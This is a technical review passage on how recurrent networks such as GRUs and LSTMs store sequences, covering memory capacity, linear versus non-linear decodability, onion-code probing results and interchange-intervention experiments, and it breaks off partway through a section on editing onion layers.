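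The vectors $A^jC$ are independent in theory, but each new one typically lies almost entirely within the space spanned by the earlier ones. The remainder shrinks so quickly that it is soon lost to rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, which has a relative precision of about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, and software then finds fewer than $N$ independent directions. Even in a well-behaved network that passes its input around a ring of 100 units, multiplying it by 0.9 at each step, the state's variance in the last direction is about a billionth of its variance in the first.

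Simulation can also overestimate capacity. If one estimates each capacity from $T$ time steps, chance correlations add roughly $N/(T-\tau)$ to the estimate at delay $\tau$, even where the true capacity is zero. For 100 units, 1,000 steps and the first 500 delays, these additions add up to about 69, on top of a true total of 100. With 10,000 steps, they still add up to about 5.

A similar numerical shortfall can occur in probing. If the linear readout needs very large weights, a GRU's state could be linearly decodable in exact arithmetic even though every probe a researcher can train on it fails.

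### Effective state size

Memory capacity measures how well past inputs can be recovered, whether or not the network uses them. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, instead measure how many dimensions a model needs to carry the influence of past inputs on future outputs. For a linear model, one matrix $T$ maps the input sequence $u$ to the output sequence, $y = Tu$. The block $H_i$ of $T$ has the columns for inputs before step $i$ and the rows for outputs from step $i$ onward. Its rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is the effective state size at step $i$. No linear recurrence with a smaller state at that step can produce the same outputs.

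If a model outputs each input after a delay of two steps, only the last two inputs can affect later outputs, so the rank is 2 even if the model's state has 64 entries. Real matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so Parnichkun and colleagues either count the singular values above a chosen tolerance or use a smooth measure based on the entropy of those values. Singular values of 1, 1 and 0.01 give an effective size of 2 with a tolerance of 0.1, and about 2.06 by the entropy measure.

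In models such as gated linear attention, the matrix depends on the input, so its rank can vary between inputs. The rank is then only a lower bound on the state size that an equivalent recurrence needs. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four kinds of attention and linear-recurrence models on synthetic recall tasks and found that higher effective state size correlated with higher accuracy.

They put LSTMs and other recurrent networks with non-linear state updates in a separate class, which the measure does not cover. The two classes can need very different state sizes for the repeat task. If each of 30 symbols is a vector with a single 1, a linear recurrence needs 270 state entries to reproduce nine of these vectors exactly. A GRU repeats the symbols with 64 entries, but its target is easier because it only has to give the right symbol the highest score.

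### Linear storage and linear access

Linear and non-linear decoding differ even with two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature is usually zero and occasionally positive, and let $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that replaces negative values with zero (a ReLU) can read $f_1$ from $h$ and $f_2$ from $-h$, and it errs only when both features are active. If each is active independently in 1% of cases, both are active in one case in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as the features become rarer, the share of variance explained by a ReLU decoder approaches 1, while the share explained by the best linear decoder stays at 1/2. The 1/2 follows from the capacity bound, since one dimension allows a total of 1 for two equally important features.

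Garg and colleagues proved how this gap grows with the number of active features. They write the state, again a sum of feature vectors, as $h = Az$. The list $z$ holds the values of $m$ features, each between −1 and 1, and at most $k$ of them are nonzero. The matrix $A$ has a column for each feature and a row for each of the state's $N$ entries. A linear decoder computes $\hat{z} = B^\top h$, and each estimate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value for every permitted $z$.

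Earlier work on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, had settled the non-linear case. Of all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed state, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable $A$, this recovers $z$ exactly. The formulas below leave out constant factors (which depend on $\varepsilon$ in the linear case), so the figures show how the requirements grow but can't be used to choose a network's size.

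| Decoder | Entries $N$ | $m$ = 1,000,000, $k$ = 10 | $m$ = 1,000,000, $k$ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, enough | $k \ln(m/k)$ | 115 | 216 |
| Linear, at least | $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$ | 500 | 1,445 |
| Linear, enough | $k^2 \ln m$ | 1,382 | 5,526 |

Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the non-linear requirement and triples or quadruples the linear one. The constants can be large. With an error limit of $\varepsilon = 1/2$, the explicit construction in the proof needs about 22,000 entries for $k = 10$. That is still far fewer than the million features, so a layer can keep many more features linearly readable than it has entries, provided few are active at once.

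The required dimension $N$ grows as $k^2$ because of interference between features. Each probe vector overlaps slightly with the other features' representation vectors, so its output includes a small error from every other active feature. In the worst case, $k$ such errors all have the same sign, so keeping their total below $\varepsilon$ requires each overlap to stay below about $\varepsilon/k$. Random directions in $N$ dimensions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, so $N$ must grow as $k^2/\varepsilon^2$.

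Garg and colleagues showed that no better arrangement avoids this by using the matrix of all overlaps, $B^\top A$, whose rank cannot exceed $N$. A matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small values elsewhere must have a high rank, so if $N$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some feature to have $2k$ others interfering with it. At least $k$ of those interfere in the same direction, and an input that activates these $k$ pushes the error past the limit.

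The guarantee covers the worst combination of features. If the $k$ active features have random signs, their interference partly cancels and grows as $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. A probe that only needs to be right on most inputs may therefore succeed with far fewer entries than the theorem requires. The theorem also assumes that the state is a sum of fixed feature vectors, which a GRU's non-linear updates do not guarantee.

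### When the right token only has to score highest

For the repeat task, each pairing of a symbol with a position is a feature, so $m = 270$ and $k = 9$. The lower bound requires $\varepsilon > k^{3/2}\sqrt{5}/\sqrt{m}$, which here means an error limit above 3.6, and that is meaningless for features worth 0 or 1. Garg and colleagues also proved a version for yes-or-no features, in which each score has to exceed a threshold exactly when its feature is present. But the proof requires groups of more than $k^2 = 81$ features, and with 270 features the groups would have only about seven each.

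A probe for tokens only has to give the correct symbol the highest of the 30 scores for a position, which is much easier than meeting a threshold. Suppose one entry of the state, $h$, stores the symbol at a position as its number, from 1 to 30. Give symbol $k$ the score $2kh - k^2$, which is a weight times the entry plus a constant. If the entry is 7, then symbol 7 scores 49, symbols 6 and 8 score 48, and all the others score less. The same works for every symbol, so a linear probe can recover every token from one entry per position, or nine entries for nine tokens.

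Nine dimensions is also the minimum for a linear probe. Even if each token is one of only two symbols, the probe separates them with one flat boundary per position, and the nine boundaries must create a separate region of the state space for each of the $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences. In eight dimensions, nine flat boundaries can create at most 511 regions. A non-linear decoder has no such minimum, since a single number with enough precision can encode all nine tokens.

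Squared-error measures understate how easily a linear probe can identify tokens. With 30 equally common symbols, a single entry explains at most 1/29 of the variance in a token's identity, yet the probe above picks the right token every time. Over nine independent tokens, a linear regression on 64 entries can explain at most 64/261 of the variance, about 25%. But a GRU with a 64-entry state has seven times as many entries as a linear probe needs to identify all nine tokens, so when such a probe fails, the cause is the code that the network learned, not a shortage of dimensions.

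The nine-entry code may still be hard for a GRU to learn. Thirty values between −1 and 1 lie only 0.07 apart, and the network would have to write each token into its own entry and keep it unchanged there until the end of the input. The bounds above do not address what networks learn when space is limited.

### Recurrent networks that must recall inputs after a delay

Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, trained small networks to output each input after a delay of $D$ steps. At each step, the network has to output one old input while holding the $D$ more recent ones. Most of their networks had a hidden state with only two entries, so with a delay of three steps, four inputs had to share two dimensions. Sharma and colleagues call this temporal superposition.

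In the fully linear version,

$$h_t = W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{y}_t = w_y \cdot h_t,$$

an input that arrived $s$ steps ago lies along the direction $w_s = W_h^s W_x$. Write $c_s = w_y \cdot w_s$ for the readout's response to an input of that age. An ideal network would have $c_D = 1$ and every other response at zero. Once the first $D$ steps are over, the expected squared error at each step is

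$$p\nu(c_D - 1)^2 + p\nu\sum_{s \neq D} c_s^2 + p^2\mu^2\sum_{s \neq s'} c_s c_{s'} - 2p^2\mu^2\sum_{s \neq D} c_s.$$

Each input is non-zero with probability $p$, and the non-zero inputs have mean $\mu$ and mean square $\nu$. (Sharma and colleagues call $\nu$ the variance, but the two are equal only when the mean is zero.) The first term penalises errors in recalling the input that the network should output at that step. The second, projection interference, penalises any response to older or newer inputs. The third, composition interference, arises when several inputs are non-zero together and the responses to them add up. The last term lowers the loss when stray responses substitute for a constant in the readout.

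If the inputs average zero, only the first two terms remain, and minimising them is the same as maximising the memory capacity at delay $D$. A single linear unit has little capacity. At a delay of three steps, its capacity is $a^6(1 - a^2)$, where $a$ is the factor by which the unit shrinks its state at each step, and the maximum over $a$ is about 0.11. With two entries in the state, the best linear solution is an inward spiral. Each step rotates and shrinks the stored inputs, so that an input points most strongly along the readout when it is due to be recalled and then fades.

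If the readout has a ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zero, an input whose direction points away from the readout no longer causes an error by itself. The network can therefore use that half of the plane to store inputs that are not yet due. Sharma and colleagues found that networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout do this only when inputs are rare. An input's direction then turns through about 270 degrees between arrival and output. When inputs are frequent, it turns through only about 90 degrees, and the change between the two arrangements is abrupt. A likely reason for the smaller rotation is that a stored input with a negative response can cancel the output that is due if both are active at once.

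With a ReLU in the recurrence as well, the directions no longer have to follow a regular spiral. When inputs were rare, these networks kept all the inputs not yet due for output in the half-plane that the readout ignores, and moved each one out only when it was due. They could also erase an old input abruptly by making its entries negative, so that the next ReLU set them to zero, whereas a linear recurrence can only let old inputs fade.

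Sharma and colleagues also gave these non-linear networks five input features of unequal importance at each step. With no delay, a two-entry state represented all five. With a delay of one step, it kept the three most important, and with longer delays it eventually kept only one. A feature that the network could not hold for the full delay was no use, so the network dropped it. In a larger test, with a 100-entry state, 75 features and a delay of two steps, the networks that performed best again stored inputs where the readout would ignore them until they were due.

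A linear probe would have trouble with a two-entry state that stores four independent inputs. The capacity bound implies that weighted sums of the two entries can explain, on average, at most half the variance of the inputs. The network, like a GRU that repeats a sequence, needs linear access only to the input it must output next.

The comparison is limited because the advantage of the ignored half-plane depends on most steps having no input, whereas the repeat task supplies a token at every step until the sequence ends. The main experiments also use only linear and ReLU networks. In a GRU or LSTM, the gates change with the input, so the same token may not follow the same path through the state each time. Even in the ReLU networks, a fixed direction for each age is strictly valid only when inputs are so rare that the state hardly ever holds two at once.

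## Probe experiments on GRUs trained to repeat a sequence

A state with 64 entries can hold nine tokens in a form that a linear probe can read, but a trained GRU may store them differently. Csordás and colleagues (BlackboxNLP workshop, November 2024) tested this with five kinds of decoder on GRUs of six sizes. They also trained a second set of GRUs that never received their own outputs as input, and linear probes did far better on the small networks in that set.

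### The repeat task

Each sequence has one to nine tokens. The length is random, and each token is drawn at random from 30 symbols, with repeats allowed. After the last token, the network receives a special symbol that marks the start of the output phase, and it must then produce the same tokens in the same order. The same GRU, with the same weights, reads and repeats the sequence. Training ignores the network's outputs while it is reading. In the output phase, each output becomes the next input.

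Csordás and colleagues generated a million training sequences. On average, about 111,000 of them have nine tokens, out of roughly 20 trillion possible sequences of that length, so a network can't do well on new sequences by memorising. They trained five networks at each state size (48, 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024) on batches of 256 sequences for up to 40,000 steps, or about ten passes through the data.

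The test set has 5,000 more sequences, none of which occurs in the training set. This condition excludes nearly all short sequences. There are only 30 possible sequences of one token and 900 of two, and a million random draws will include all of them. The draws miss about 2% of the 27,000 sequences of three tokens, so nearly all the test sequences must have four to nine tokens. If the probes were scored on the same set, a score of 1% doesn't mean that a linear probe fails on sequences of one or two tokens, because the test set contains none.

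### Five decoders for the same state

Every decoder starts from the frozen GRU's hidden state after the last input token. The linear probe and the MLP both compute all 270 scores, 30 for each of the nine positions, in one step. Csordás and colleagues do not report how wide the MLP's hidden layer was.

Two of the decoders are new GRUs that start from the recorded state and output one token at a time. One receives each of its own outputs as its next input, like the original network. Csordás and colleagues included it to check that the decoding is easy to learn. The other receives no feedback, so it has to track its progress in its own state.

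The fifth decoder, the onion probe, follows the peeling procedure described earlier for onion codes. Let $h^{(0)}$ be the recorded state. For each position $k$ the probe computes

$$\hat{x}_k = \arg\max\, C\big(h^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad h^{(k)} = h^{(k-1)} - s_k \odot e(\hat{x}_k),$$

$$s_k = a \odot \gamma^k + \beta k + b.$$

The classifier $C$ is a small MLP that predicts the current token, and the same classifier is used at all nine positions. The probe then subtracts the learned vector $e(\hat{x}_k)$ for the predicted token, scaled by $s_k$, and passes the remainder to the classifier again. The vectors $a$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are also learned. Each has one number per entry of the state, so each entry can shrink at its own rate, with a linear term added to the exponential one.

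The classifier includes layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard mean and spread. Csordás and colleagues found that it is unnecessary in principle but greatly speeds up training. This is probably because the remainder shrinks with each token removed, and normalisation brings it back to a size the classifier can work with.

### Accuracy at six state sizes

The table gives exact-match accuracies for the GRUs trained with feedback, averaged over five runs.

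| Decoder | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| MLP | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

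The runs agree closely. The largest standard deviation in the table is 0.08, for the GRU decoder without feedback at size 64, and the others are 0.04 or less. At the two smallest sizes, the new GRU decoder with feedback scores slightly higher than the network that produced the states, so these states contain a little more information than the original network outputs.

The networks perform almost equally well at sizes 64 and 256, but the linear probe's score rises from 1% to 89%. A researcher who saw only the networks' outputs would have no reason to suspect that they store the sequence differently.

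Scoring by exact match probably makes this rise look steeper than it is. If the test lengths are spread evenly from four to nine, and a probe's errors are independent and equally common at every position, scores of 1%, 31% and 89% correspond to getting about 43%, 83% and 98% of individual tokens right. The real figures could be quite different, since an onion code should make early tokens much easier to read than late ones. Still, this rough estimate suggests that the linear probe may recover many of the tokens from a 64-entry state, although it almost never recovers a whole sequence.

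At size 128, the three decoders without feedback score 31%, 55% and 86%. These states are not linearly readable, but a somewhat stronger decoder can mostly read them. The averages don't show whether such a network stores only some positions in a readable form or stores all of them in a form that is slightly hard to read. Accuracies for each position would help to distinguish these cases, but Csordás and colleagues do not report them.

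### Small networks that a linear probe can read

For the second set of GRUs, Csordás and colleagues kept the task and state sizes the same but replaced the feedback with the same padding symbol at every output step. The input no longer contains what the network has just produced, so the state has to carry both the tokens and the network's place in the sequence.

| Decoder | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 and above |
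|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MLP | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU without feedback | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GRU with feedback | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At size 64, these networks solve the task slightly better than the networks with feedback, and the linear probe recovers 89% of their sequences, compared with 1% for the networks with feedback. The probe reads their states as well as it reads those of networks with feedback four times as large. Small size alone therefore does not force a GRU to use a code that a linear probe can't read.

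This result also weakens Csordás and colleagues' explanation for the onion code, which is that small states lack room for a separate direction for every pairing of symbol and position. The networks without feedback must distinguish the same 270 pairings (not 300, as the paper says) in the same 64 entries, and they make almost no errors. So a lack of room can't be the whole reason the networks with feedback store the tokens differently.

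The size of the state still matters. At 48 entries, the networks without feedback reach only 88%, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs, and the linear probe recovers 31% of their sequences. The MLP's accuracy varies even more, by 25 points. Networks with feedback reach 95% at this size and hardly vary between runs. Feedback seems to let the network use a more compact code, which it comes to depend on when the state is small.

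A linear recurrence shows why feedback can make such a difference. Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, trained networks with 128-entry states to output a sequence of eight symbols two, three or four times and then stop. One type, a linear state-space model, updates its state by $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + W_x x_t$ and scores the possible outputs by $W_y h_t$. During output the input is zero, so the scores $k$ steps later are

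$$W_y A^k h,$$

where $h$ is the state at the start of the output phase. For each $k$, this is a fixed matrix multiplied by the state, which is exactly what a linear probe computes. If the network repeats a sequence correctly, a linear probe with these weights must recover every token of it from the one vector $h$. The five state-space models that Dräger trained made no copying errors on the new sequences used in the analyses, so their states are linearly decodable without anyone having to train a probe.

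This guarantee does not hold when the network's output is fed back as input. The network outputs the symbol with the highest score, and choosing that symbol is a non-linear operation, so later states depend non-linearly on $h$ even if the update itself is linear. The toy onion model described earlier works this way. Its memory only adds and subtracts scaled vectors, and all its non-linearity comes from choosing each output.

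The argument makes the 89% less surprising, but it does not prove that GRUs without feedback have readable states, because a GRU's update is non-linear with or without feedback. To use an onion code without feedback, the network would have to identify the token in the largest remaining layer and remove it within its own update. Dräger's other networks, which apply a $\tanh$ at every step, do keep track of their own place in the output. Dräger subtracted the average state for each emitted symbol, then estimated the number of remaining steps from just two directions of the state. This linear readout explained between 73% and 98% of the variance in the five networks.

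It is less clear why the GRUs with feedback don't learn the readable code too. A 64-entry state has room for it, and a network could in principle learn to ignore the tokens fed back to it. But the loss depends only on the outputs, so training doesn't reward a readable state. The onion code may be easier to learn when the next input always contains the token that has to be removed.

### How the update gates close

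The gate plots that gave Csordás and colleagues the idea of an onion code cover one network with 64 entries and one with 1,024. In the large network, gates close sharply at different positions across all 1,024 entries. The network therefore reserves individual entries, rather than combinations of them, for particular positions.

In the 64-entry network, all the gates close gradually and together, and no entry is specific to one position. Each token changes all the entries a little less than the previous token did, as one would expect if the network encoded position by the size of the change.

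The plot doesn't show whether the sizes follow the regular schedule of the toy model. If each new candidate state again depends only on the current token, the gate values at the nine positions would have to be about 1, 0.29, 0.10, 0.04, 0.016, 0.006, 0.0025, 0.001 and 0.0004 for every token to contribute 0.4 times as much as the one before. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, the last five would look closed. A network that used a different factor for late tokens, or mixed them together, could produce a similar plot.

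Gates that close together are also compatible with codes other than the onion. The gate determines how much of the candidate state enters, but the candidate depends on both the previous state and the token. So the same symbol can push the state in a different direction at position two than at position seven, even if the gates treat all the entries alike. A plot of the gates in a 64-entry network without feedback would have been a useful comparison, because a linear probe can read that network's state. Csordás and colleagues show plots only for the two networks described here.

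### What the onion probe's success can establish

On the 64-entry networks with feedback, the onion probe scores 97% and the linear probe scores 1%. The onion probe also scores 96% on the 64-entry networks without feedback, which a linear probe can mostly read, and 100% on every network with 128 entries or more, with or without feedback. These include the 1,024-entry GRUs, in which each position has its own entries. The onion probe's high score on the 64-entry networks with feedback is therefore not enough to show that they use the code it was designed for.

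The probe is flexible enough to read many kinds of state. Its classifier is non-linear, it learns its own vector for each symbol, and it has four adjustable numbers per entry for the schedule of scales. If entries shrink at different rates, the probe can assign some mostly to early tokens and others mostly to late ones. Its success therefore shows that the state contains the sequence and that a decoder can extract it by repeated guessing and subtraction, but not that the network arranged the tokens in layers of decreasing size.

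The probe's learned scales would be more informative. If $\gamma$ were well below 1 and similar in every entry, and the straight-line term were small, the fitted probe would closely match an onion code. Csordás and colleagues do not report these values. A probe with one shared scale for all entries would be a stricter test, since it could not imitate a separate subspace for each position.

The results from the other decoders narrow down the possible codes more than the onion probe's result does. A GRU decoder with feedback also recovers 98% of the sequences at size 64, without any built-in assumption about layers. The small networks with feedback differ from the others in that the linear probe and the MLP fail on them, while both decoders that feed back their guesses succeed. An onion code would produce this pattern, but so would any other code in which reading one token depends on knowing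 the tokens before it. Csordás and colleagues edited the state and checked the network's output to find out whether the tokens are stored at different scales.

### Whether decoding without feedback is impossible

Csordás and colleagues conclude from the failed probes that once a network has learned an onion representation, "it is impossible to decode it with a non-autoregressive decoder". But their experiment shows only that the decoders they tried did badly, and one of these, the GRU decoder without feedback, still recovered a quarter of the sequences from the 64-entry states and a tenth from the 48-entry ones.

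The onion probe itself is a counterexample if the claim is about what the state makes possible. Its only input is the state. It computes the first guess from $h$, then the second from $h$ and the first guess, and since the first guess was already a function of $h$, the second is too. The same holds for all nine:

$$\hat{x}_1 = f_1(h), \qquad \hat{x}_2 = f_2\big(h, f_1(h)\big), \qquad \dots$$

In its equations, the onion probe uses its own earlier guesses, right or wrong, so the feedback adds no information from outside the state. The nine steps could be written as a single deep network with nine copies of the classifier, each followed by a choice and a subtraction. This network would take only the state as input and recover 97% of the sequences. If the probe instead received the correct earlier tokens at each step, it would already have eight of the nine tokens at the last position, and an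 early mistake would not affect later guesses.

The MLP's failure is also hard to interpret without knowing its width. For the one-number onion code discussed earlier, an MLP with one hidden layer needs at least 510 units to read the ninth of nine two-valued tokens. That figure doesn't apply to the GRU, whose code has 64 entries and 30 symbols, but it shows that a code that is easy to peel one token at a time can require a very wide network to decode all at once. An MLP with a few hundred hidden units and one with 10,000 might give quite different results. More layers could also help, because each could remove part of what the earlier ones had identified.

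Training may also have held back the simpler probes. Late tokens in an onion code contribute very little to the state, and gradient descent is slow to build up the large weights needed to detect them, even in a linear probe, which has no poor local minima. Layer normalisation made the onion probe much faster to train, but the descriptions of the linear probe and the MLP do not mention it. Solving for the linear weights directly, or first rescaling the state along each of its main directions, would show how much of the failure comes from the code and how much from the fitting. Slow fitting is unlikely to explain all of the gap between 1% and 89% on states of the same size, but it could have lowered the weaker scores somewhat.

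### Related experiments on LSTMs and the lack of a replication

No published work appears to have replicated the 1% result, either with small GRUs or with LSTMs of similar size. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs and other gated networks would also benefit from onion codes, but they tested only GRUs.

*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) is the closest follow-up. It examines one LSTM model that another group had trained to repeat English words, phoneme by phoneme. The model has 128 entries in each of its two state vectors because its designers chose the smallest network that could repeat all 30,000 training words perfectly. It also repeats 97% of invented words that follow English sound patterns. Unlike the GRUs, it uses one LSTM to read the word and another to repeat it.

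Momeni and colleagues measured each phoneme's contribution as the change in the joined hidden and cell vectors when that phoneme arrived. The changes were largest for the first phoneme and shrank with position, as an onion code requires. Three untrained networks of the same design showed no such decline, so the pattern comes from training rather than from the LSTM architecture. But the direction of a phoneme's contribution also turned with position, so the same phoneme's contributions pointed in similar directions at neighbouring positions and were nearly at right angles at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues call this code of shrinking size and turning direction a spiral.

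The change in the state is an imperfect measure of what the network stores about a phoneme. When a new phoneme arrives, the forget gate can also fade older content, and the measured change includes that fading. Later steps can shrink or alter the new content before the word ends. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge that surrounding phonemes could account for some of the turning, and they edited the state to test whether the network relies on a regular rotation.

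A spiral code should be easier for a linear probe to read than a pure onion code. Momeni and colleagues relate both to tensor product representations, in which the state is a sum of token vectors, each combined with a vector for its position. If the position vectors are linearly independent, a linear probe can isolate any position by cancelling the others. In a pure onion code, the position vectors differ only in length, so a probe can't do this. The rotation in a spiral code gives them different directions, which allows some cancellation, though the contributions of late phonemes are still small and easily obscured by the larger ones.

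Nobody has reported linear-probe accuracies for this network. They would need careful interpretation because English restricts which sounds can follow one another, so a probe could correctly guess some phonemes from others that are easier to read. The repeat task rules out such guessing because its sequences are random. The edits by Momeni and colleagues also indicate that the stored sequence is in the cell state, so a probe on the hidden state alone might miss it.

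*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) uses linear probes on larger recurrent networks that copy or reverse random sequences. These are simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, all with one layer and a 256-entry hidden state. Csordás and colleagues found that 256 entries were already enough for a linear probe to recover 89% of the sequences. A direct test on LSTMs would need much smaller networks, trained both with and without feedback, and separate probes for the hidden state and the cell state.

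## Interventions that rewrite the stored sequence

The onion probe can decode sequences from GRUs that store them in quite different ways, so Csordás and colleagues could not determine from its high scores how a given network stores its sequence. Editing the state is a more direct test. If one part of the state holds the third token, changing only that part should change that token in the output and leave the others unchanged.

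Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, show that values which correlate with a count may not be enough to change it. They trained an LSTM of size 20 to read a row of tokens and then produce the same number. Two entries in its state followed the count closely enough that it could be estimated from them. But when Grant and colleagues copied both entries from one sequence into another, the network produced the matching number of tokens in only 40% of trials. The errors followed no pattern, such as being off by one.

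### Swapping part of a state

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on both, replaces part of the base state with the same part of the source state, and lets the network continue. The researcher predicts the output from a hypothesis about what that part stores.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the choice of "part" with a tiny network that reports whether two inputs are both 1. It computes

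$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and answers "yes" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Suppose we guess that $h_1$ stores the first input. For the base (0, 1) the state is (−0.34, 0.94), and for the source (1, 1) it is (0.60, 1.28). Copying $h_1$ from the source should turn the first input into a 1 and the answer into "yes". But the new state, (0.60, 0.94), adds up to only 1.54, and the network answers "no".

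The guess fails because the network has rotated its inputs by 20 degrees. If we rotate the state back, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we then copy the first coordinate into the second and rotate the state by 20 degrees again, we get (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "yes".

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the outputs after each swap match what the hypothesis predicts. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on new pairs of inputs that give the predicted result. On a task that compares two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues got at most 60% by searching through groups of whole neurons and up to 100% with DAS.

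A trained rotation could also exploit chance patterns in the network's weights. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on networks with random weights that performed at chance. DAS failed on small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. Success with DAS therefore calls for more caution when the hidden state is very large.

### Assigning dimensions to positions

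To test for position-specific subspaces, Csordás and colleagues started from the sequence that the network should output after the swap. They selected each position with a probability of one half, then put random tokens in the selected positions to make the base and in all the others to make the source. With four tokens and positions 1 and 3 selected, a pair might look like this:

| Sequence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
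|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | k | d | m | c |
| Source | b | p | a | t |
| Expected output | b | d | a | c |

The GRU reads both sequences, which gives the states $h_\text{base}$ and $h_\text{source}$. A learned rotation $R$ turns both. The dimensions assigned to positions 1 and 3 then come from the source and the rest from the base, and the inverse rotation $R^\top$ returns the result to the GRU's own coordinates:

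$$\hat{h} = R^\top\big(m \odot R h_\text{source} + (1 - m) \odot R h_\text{base}\big).$$

The list $m$ contains a 1 for each dimension that belongs to a selected position and a 0 for every other dimension. Starting from $\hat{h}$, the GRU must output all four expected tokens. If the dimensions for position 3 also carried some information about position 2, the swap would copy some information about the source's p, and the output could be wrong at an unselected position.

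Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions each position needs. A network might well use more dimensions for the first token, which every training sequence has, than for the ninth, which only one in nine has. Csordás and colleagues therefore trained an assignment of dimensions to positions along with the rotation. Each rotated dimension goes to one of the nine positions or to none, so some dimensions can hold other information, such as the sequence's length. Gradient descent cannot adjust a discrete choice directly, so they used the Gumbel-softmax, which draws a random choice and passes approximate gradients to the scores that determine its probabilities.

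### Three hypotheses about the stored sequence

Csordás and colleagues tested three ideas on the GRUs trained with feedback, moving to the next when one failed on the smaller networks. The table shows how often the GRU output exactly the expected sequence after an edit, averaged over five networks of each size.

| What the edit replaces | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
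| Single-token subspaces | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Token-pair subspaces | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A layer of an onion code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Swapping single-token subspaces works almost perfectly in the two largest sizes. This is good evidence that those networks keep each position in its own part of the state and use it for output. (The paper's introduction also counts the 128-entry networks among those with position-specific subspaces, but its own result for them is 1%.)

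The next idea was that a GRU stores overlapping pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the sequence "d a c", it would store "d a" and "a c". Pairs suit a network that receives its own outputs, because after producing "a" it can find the pair that begins with "a" and output the second token. When a token repeats, as in "a b a c", both "a b" and "a c" begin with "a", so the network needs another mechanism to choose between them. The GRUs do reproduce such sequences, and Csordás and colleagues concede that pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

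A token in the middle of a sequence belongs to two pairs, one with each neighbour, so changing it means replacing two subspaces. The source sequence must have the same neighbouring tokens as the base sequence, since the pairs include them. Csordás and colleagues replaced only one token at a time in this intervention, because replacing many would have swapped most of the state at once.

The two tests therefore differ in difficulty as well as in hypothesis. If the test lengths are spread evenly from four to nine and each replacement fails independently, a score of 18% on the single-token test would mean that an individual replacement succeeds roughly half the time. That is still far below the 97% for pairs, but the gap is smaller than the one in the table. The matching neighbours also make the pair test more lenient, because a GRU that stored single tokens in a form that varies with the tokens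 next to them would pass it without storing pairs as such.

Neither kind of subspace works at sizes 48 and 64. DAS might simply have been unable to find subspaces in such small states, so Csordás and colleagues applied it to the GRUs trained without feedback:

| What the edit replaces, no feedback | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token subspaces | 0.06 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
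| Token-pair subspaces | 0.18 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A layer of an onion code | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

DAS can evidently find token-pair subspaces in 64 entries when they exist, so its 1% result on the 64-entry networks with feedback is probably due to those networks rather than to DAS. The check does not cover the smallest size, 48 entries, where no edit works well without feedback and the networks themselves make errors on 12% of sequences.

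### Editing one layer of an onion

If a GRU uses an onion code, replacing the token at position $j$ means subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both at the scale for that position. The edit is

$$h' = h + s_j \odot \big(e(\text{new}) - e(\text{old})\big), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^j + \beta j + b.$$

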